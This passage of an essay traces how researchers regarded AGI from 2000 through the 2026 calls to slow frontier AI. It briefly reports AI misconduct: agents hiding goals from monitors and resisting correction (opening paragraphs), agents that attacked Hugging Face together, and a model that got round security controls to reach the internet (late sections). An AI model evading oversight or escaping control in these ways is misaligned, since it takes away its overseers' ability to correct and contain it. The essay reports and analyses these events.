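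Sceptics would be most troubled by an agent that pursued the same unapproved goal across unrelated tasks, hid it from monitors and resisted correction. The 2026 incidents described above all happened during hacking tests, so a sceptic can attribute them to mistakes in the tests' design. It would be much harder to explain an agent that secretly kept access to computers after its task had ended in that way.

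Both sides need assessors who can look for such evidence without a company's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risk of agents operating without authorization inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such arrangements fall far short of the independence required of bank examiners. An annual assessment with guaranteed access would show whether incidents were becoming rarer or only harder to find as agents became more capable.

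## How researchers regarded AGI from 2000 to 2022

In 2000, most AI researchers avoided the question of when machines might match human intelligence. Nobody had proved that human-level AI was impossible, but earlier researchers had promised it and failed to deliver. By contrast, the largest AI companies now employ people to study whether their systems could escape human control.

### Why the subject was embarrassing

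The founders of AI research set out to build general intelligence. In their proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which Dr. Dobb's quotes, they conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten men could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had attended the workshop, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

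Twenty years later, in the mid-1980s, commercial and government funding for the field disappeared, according to a New York Times article that pharos (2005) copied to a mailing list in *Any progress towards AI at all?*. Some researchers began to talk about an "AI winter". Many of those who stayed worked on narrower problems, where they could show results. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

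Some older researchers regretted the change. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth founders, complained that the field was neglecting its deepest long-range goals, according to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist. Nils Nilsson thought concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some of his colleagues, who would rather build aids to human thought than mechanize human-level intelligence. Santilli reproduces Nilsson's complaint on a personal website.

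This caution made sense for researchers who depended on grants, and their narrower work produced useful programs. But the caution also meant that few specialists studied how human-level AI might come about or what would follow, so the profession had little research to support its confidence that such AI was far away.

### Warnings from outside the field

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired magazine. Joy had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but recent work on molecular electronics had persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years. At one doubling every 18 months, machines in 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible,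 and that it would then be a small step to a robot that could build improved copies of itself.

Joy was most afraid of self-replication, because a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could make such things with knowledge alone. His argument about robots had an obvious gap, because it inferred intelligence from computing power without explaining where the software would come from. He acknowledged that the ability to think was "so clearly absent" from the machines he had designed that it had always seemed very far off.

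Joy's reputation as an engineer drew attention to the idea. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote in July that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his worries on CNN. But the attention didn't mean that people agreed with him, and he had no new result to show AI researchers.

On 27 July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky, who was 20 and self-taught, at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but he later concluded that a carelessly designed superintelligence could be disastrous. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described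 the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Ray Kurzweil, whose 1998 conversation with Joy had started Joy's worrying, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He extrapolated exponential trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029. That October, five robot vehicles finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert. The New York Times article that pharos copied mentions talk of an "AI spring". The vehicles impressed researchers far more than Kurzweil's extrapolations did, but they were a long way from general intelligence.

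### How AGI got its name

Researchers who still wanted to pursue the original goal needed a name for it, since "AI" had come to mean the narrower work. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

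Goertzel didn't love the phrase "artificial general intelligence" but preferred it to "strong AI", the term Kurzweil used. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned a few years later that Mark Gubrud had already used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security.

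Early users of the term meant slightly different things by it. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. In 2007 Goertzel and Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, wrote that an AGI need only have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A machine that knew very little but could learn almost anything would qualify under their definition but not under Gubrud's. Chollet, who cares about efficient learning, differs in the same way from forecasters who ask which jobs a system can do.

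The book *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in 2005 according to Goertzel, and in 2006 according to Wang's (2007) online history of the same title. About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006. Most of the field did not accept their approach, so they started their own conference in 2008 and their own journal in 2009. In the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections, including that AGI was impossible, already covered by existing AI research, nothing but hype, or dangerous. The range of objections suggests that critics did not agree on why they rejected the idea. The new community had not yet agreed on a method, and it had few results that might have persuaded sceptics.

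### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

By 2008 AI researchers found the public discussion hard to ignore. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He told The New York Times that the association would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He also compared some technologists' hopes to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will rise to heaven.

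*More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) lists 25 panellists, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known sceptics. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organizers chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

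Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that had studied these fears wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs' interim report says little about the reasons. The closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

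Slow progress was a fair reason to expect human-level AI to take a long time. It was much weaker evidence against Good's claim that progress would speed up once machines could design better machines. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely the different versions were. Without a better definition, it is hard to know exactly what the majority had rejected.

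The panel did better on nearer dangers, such as malicious software that could learn about its victims. Members also asked what a criminal could do with a synthetic voice that passed for a human one. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off, but that the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data.

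At least one panellist, David McAllester, disagreed about the singularity. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reported a conversation in which McAllester said it would definitely happen and might do so within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself and then repeat the process. Fortnow objected that human self-awareness and reasoning are beyond any machine. A commenter compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. McAllester's first milestone was reached within two decades, though that doesn't show that the second will follow.

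### DeepMind and deep learning

Legg, who had named AGI, set out to build it. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. They described their mission as solving intelligence. Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, also funded the Singularity Institute, and Hassabis and Legg met him through its annual summit. The small community that took AGI seriously therefore helped finance it before most AI researchers had changed their minds. When Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level software would first require advances in neuroscience, DeepMind had not published any system that was evidence against this.

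A 2012 result from the University of Toronto persuaded many researchers to use neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and may make five guesses for each. All five of their network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They had trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. Neural networks soon became the standard method for recognizing images and speech.

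About five years after the AAAI panel he had chaired with Horvitz, Bart Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view and that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than 50 years of trying. In his view, even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, had driven "blind". Researchers had developed many planning and reasoning techniques on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the surroundings, and a robot could now combine those techniques with working perception.

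The core ideas behind the new networks dated from the mid-1980s, but researchers had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's hypothesis that hardware is what limits AI. Joy's argument had relied on that hypothesis without such evidence. Selman also noted that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. This casts doubt on the 2009 panel's conclusions, because its members had judged what was likely from the state of a field that was about to change. But success at perception didn't show that more hardware would also produce common sense, and Selman listed that as an open question.

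In December 2013, DeepMind showed that one learning method could master several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and beat an expert human player at three of the seven it tried. Google bought the company the next month for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Selman also gave commercial interest as a reason, saying it was on a scale the field had never seen. The purchase was weak evidence that AGI was near, since Google could profit from much less capable AI, but it made working on AGI a respectable career.

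### Bostrom's book and the open letter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave the fullest account yet of how a machine far more capable than people could come about and why it would be hard to control. He built on the arguments about goals and power that he and Omohundro had already published. He did not claim that a breakthrough was close, so researchers could not refute him by pointing out how limited existing programs were.

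Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, none of them AI researchers, spread concern about AI when they all voiced alarm within about a year. Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, quotes Gates as saying, "I don't understand why some people are not concerned." Many in the field thought such warnings were exaggerated.

The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015, the institute brought together AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Horvitz, Selman and the founders of DeepMind signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. Signing did not commit anyone to a belief in superintelligence, which helps explain why so many people signed.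 But the letter allowed researchers to work on long-term safety without seeming to predict the end of the world.

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works if the danger is remote and people will have plenty of time to respond once it appears. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, later compared AI research to a project to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. His version fits better if researchers are trying to build AGI, as DeepMind's founders said they were.

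In spring 2015, Ramez Naam published a list of researchers who doubted the danger. Scott Alexander replied in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of prominent researchers who had warned of extreme risk or expected a singularity fairly soon. He did not think the two lists showed a real controversy, because both groups opposed panic and the sceptics would accept some of the early research that the worried researchers wanted. This fairly described what each side wanted done, but it left out how differently they estimated the chance of disaster.

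In December 2015 Altman, Musk, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly. Fear of AGI had now helped create a second laboratory trying to build it, partly because the founders did not want Google alone to control the technology.

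Researchers also began to turn the philosophers' worries into engineering problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or earn its reward by covering up a mess instead of removing it. Engineers could study such failures in existing systems without taking a position on superintelligence.

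### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first panel report. Horvitz had started the study as a successor to the 2009 panel, and Peter Stone, who had also served on that panel, chaired the new one. The panellists found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own. Their conclusion concerned the near future, and they had been asked to look mainly at life in a typical North American city up to 2030.

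The same month, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat. He relied on a poll that AAAI had sent on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll's single question repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

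| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his measure 92.5% of the Fellows agreed with him. Russell was one of those Fellows and had answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale University, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they pointed out that the poll had not asked about danger. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still think the world should prepare for it, just as people worry about climate change decades ahead. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

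Both headlines therefore depended on the same 54 people. Each Fellow also had to give a single date, so the results don't show how uncertain they were. Suppose those 54 each put the chance of superintelligence within 25 years at 20%, the six who chose an earlier date put it at 60%, and the rest put it at zero. The average would be 18%. If the 54 had instead put it at 1%, the average would be about 5%, but the published results would be the same.

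For evidence about danger, Dafoe and Russell used a survey, cited by Bostrom, that was sent to the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. The survey asked about danger directly, but only 29 of the 100 replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Dafoe and Russell's reply is therefore more convincing about the limits of Etzioni's poll than about what most researchers believed.

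They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within the next 24 hours. This shows that an expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Simon's twenty-year forecast was the opposite mistake.

Etzioni responded on 2 November, apologizing for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but still disagreed about many of the details. In an interview with Inverse, he said it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI over 50 or 100 years or more. By then the two sides disagreed more about how urgent the problem was than about whether it was real.

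Researchers returned to Asilomar in January 2017 for another meeting organized by the Future of Life Institute. They agreed on 23 principles. One advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there was no consensus. Another called for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. The AAAI panel that met there eight years earlier had wanted to reassure the public. The new meeting drew people who already cared about the subject, so opinion across the whole profession had probably changed less. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was still writing that researchers had built nothing close to human-level intelligence, which he thought showed how hard the goal was (Brooks, 2018).

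### GPT-3 and the scaling results

Until 2020, people who expected AGI soon could point to results in games and perception, but they had no formula connecting what developers spent with what they got. In January, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, based on experiments at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the prediction penalty, the same −ln *p* that developers use in pretraining. As long as data and training time did not run short, the average penalty fell with the number of parameters *N* according to

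penalty ∝ *N*^−0.076

A model with ten times as many parameters had a penalty about 16% lower. The gain was modest for the cost, but it was predictable and showed little sign of stopping over the range tested. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. OpenAI had the money to train one because Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019.

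In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Given examples of two-digit addition, it got every sum in the test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. By Kaplan's formula, the two models' penalties should differ by only about 18%. A small, steady improvement in prediction could therefore make a model much better at a particular task, although nobody could say in advance which task.

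GPT-3 also made progress on common sense, one of the unknowns on Selman's slides. He had taken an example from Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A reader has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table. GPT-3 answered about 88% of a standard set of such questions correctly, though some of them had appeared in its training text. On a harder set, it scored 78% when given a few examples, compared with 94% for people.

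Earlier that year Etzioni had published a list of warning signs that AGI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about it, mentions fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, machines that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test that use questions like the one about the ball. GPT-3 nearly met the last of these within months. The others were still far from being met, so both sceptics and enthusiasts could cite the list.

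In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained with the same amount of computing power as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Better methods could evidently add to the gains from greater spending, but developers would now also need far more text.

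Many researchers still denied that any of this led to AGI. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model strings words together according to how they occur in its training text, without reference to meaning. Their argument was about understanding and did not by itself limit which tasks a model could do. Marcus did argue for a limit in March 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. Two months later DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm, though it did many of its tasks less well than specialists. Nando de Freitas, a research director at the company, responded to a sceptical article about Gato by declaring that "the game is over" and that the remaining work was a matter of scale.

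## How AGI became a mainstream and disputed goal after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Programmers had been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years, but now anyone could talk to a language model for free, and within months tens of millions of people did. Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI, according to press reports. In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, where he described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and said OpenAI's mission was to make sure everyone benefited. DeepMind's founders had set themselves much the same goal in 2010, when few researchers would have said they shared it.

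AGI has since become mainstream in that companies and investors spend enormous sums on it and politicians and newspapers discuss it. It is less clear whether most AI researchers believe AGI is close or is the right goal, and the letters and announcements of these years are poor evidence of what they think.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In a letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and Marcus among the signatories. Marcus doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but the letter gave sceptics other reasons to sign, since *FLI open letter* mentions propaganda and job losses as well as minds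 that might outsmart and replace us. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, still called the race out of control and unregulated. Other critics of the companies disliked the letter. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, whose paper on "stochastic parrots" the letter had cited, said it focused too much on imagined future minds. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power.

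On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever, Legg and Gates signed it. So did Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel that recorded scepticism about such fears. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day, said the organizers hoped to move the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without embarrassment.

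The sentence was easy to sign because it left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what to do about it. Someone who put the risk at 1% over a century could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50% within ten years. The statement showed that many prominent researchers took the danger seriously, but not how large they thought it was.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

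Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

Hinton's main reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Developers can run thousands of copies of one network on different text and then combine the changes to their parameters, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned. People have to put their knowledge into words, and most of it gets lost. Hinton also noticed that a language model knows far more facts than any person, although it has only about a trillion connections, compared with about a hundred trillion in the brain. He inferred that its learning method might be better than the brain's.

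Developers do train networks by combining updates in this way, so the first point is hard to dispute. The second is weaker because a language model needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's measure rates a learner lower the more experience it needs, so by that measure the model learns less efficiently than a child.

Bengio signed the pause letter, as Mila, the research institute he founded in Montreal, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He later told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

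LeCun looked at the same systems and was not persuaded, and the three prizewinners have disagreed ever since. Hinton and Bengio had no measurement in 2023 that LeCun lacked, but their change of mind still deserves some weight because it contradicted what they had long believed and implied that their own work might do great harm. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knew how to make a sensible one (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). By November he was warning that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

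### From AGI to superintelligence

Other company leaders soon adopted the goal. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, too, was trying to build general intelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI that spring and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November. Mint's *Superintelligence is AI’s next frontier*, published that month, defined the new goal as AI that exceeds human performance at all tasks.

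The companies announced this second goal before showing they could reach the first. GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after Altman's post, disappointed those who had expected AGI. A grander aim may have helped attract investors and staff at a time when Meta, according to press reports, was offering some researchers more than $100 million. AGI also mattered legally, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have done so.

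On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose preamble says that many leading AI companies want to build superintelligence within the coming decade. The signatories call for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within days and later 134,015.

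Russell, who signed, said the proposed prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it could be hard to distinguish from a ban, because nobody has specified what would count as a broad consensus. If a tenth of researchers could prevent a consensus by holding out, the prohibition might never end. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. They had agreed in 2023 that AI might cause extinction, but that did not commit their companies to anything. A prohibition would have stopped the work they were raising money for.

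*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 was more specific. It called for superintelligence to be prohibited and also opposed any design that would let an AI system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. A regulator could check for some of these abilities without first deciding what counts as superintelligence.

### Objections to AGI as a goal

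Most people who signed these statements worried about how companies would build AGI, or how soon. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres think nobody should try to build it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the goal comes from a family of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They trace these movements back to early twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse belong to the same tradition, since both treat AGI as the most important event in history.

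The history since 2000 partly supports them. Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind, and fear of AGI was one reason OpenAI was founded. But an idea with disreputable origins can still be correct, and an engineer can work on AGI without accepting any of these philosophies.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which seems stronger. Engineers normally decide what a system is for and under what conditions it has to work, then test it under those conditions. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can show that it is safe. A developer might answer that employers hire people without testing them on every task. But employers have long experience of how people fail, while AI systems still fail in ways that surprise the companies that build them.

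In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that the goal creates for research. Researchers who all say "AGI" appear to agree when they mean different things. A vague target makes bad science worse, because nobody can say what result would count against a claim. People treat the choice of goal as a technical matter, although it depends on what they value. Researchers can adopt a goal because it attracts money, whatever its merits. They also put off deciding which kinds of generality they need, and the postponed decisions accumulate. Finally, the goal excludes people outside a narrow group from deciding what AI should be for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the communities that AI affects.

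The argument about false agreement has held up well. Noah Smith wrote in July 2026 that AGI was "certainly here", but ARC Prize later would not call GPT-6 Astra AGI even after its near-perfect score. Both could be right by their own definitions. The other arguments are harder to test. DeepMind's founders produced useful science while pursuing a very vague goal, though we can't know what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. OpenAI has adopted a more specific target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That meets the demand for specific goals but not for varied ones, and it gives the public no more say.

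None of these objections implies that AGI is impossible or far away, and they would be more urgent to someone who expects the companies to succeed.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, a group of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automated research could carry AI "beyond our ability to understand or control". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace. They did not ask their employers to slow down, because they thought competition made it very hard for any company or country to do so alone. According to one comment published with the statement, a bad implementation could make things worse.

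Early in September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a fanatical group. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

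Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because there was nothing useful to do with the time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but applies less well to treaties, inspections and laws, which take years to prepare and do not require a dangerous model to study. The employees complained in July that the world still lacked such tools.

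Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had publicly supported a slower pace. Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. According to a September report by ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model for safety reasons.

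Others doubted the people making the proposal, or their ability to carry it out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but objected to letting an industry regulate itself on the advice of the company that was winning. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. When world leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations later that month, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* and asked for practical solutions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee the technology.

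In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title used a term that academic researchers had avoided for decades. The accord covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty.

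### Superintelligence "is arriving"

On 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his argument that models no longer need more intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, but still lack specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. The same day, Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

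Wang infers a great deal from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The remaining gaps he lists also resemble the obstacles that Narayanan and Cowen expect to take decades to overcome. Even if he is right that the models are intelligent enough, the change could be slow.

He also wrote that people could hardly control unlimited self-improvement, and that the whole industry would probably have to act differently. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Wang answered critics by citing the delay to Muse, Meta's support for the accord, and Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of self-improvement.

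On 30 November, exactly four years after ChatGPT's release, Amodei and Altman both asked for limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law but said a full stop would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January and might delay it further. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects would continue and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security work. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

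His most original proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This rule would hardly affect a company that makes one large advance a year. But if AI systems began to design their successors in days, a 90-day wait would limit them to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would allow about 26. A company could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model.

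Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were far beyond our understanding. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity comes from the prediction penalty that developers use in pretraining:

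perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower values mean better prediction.

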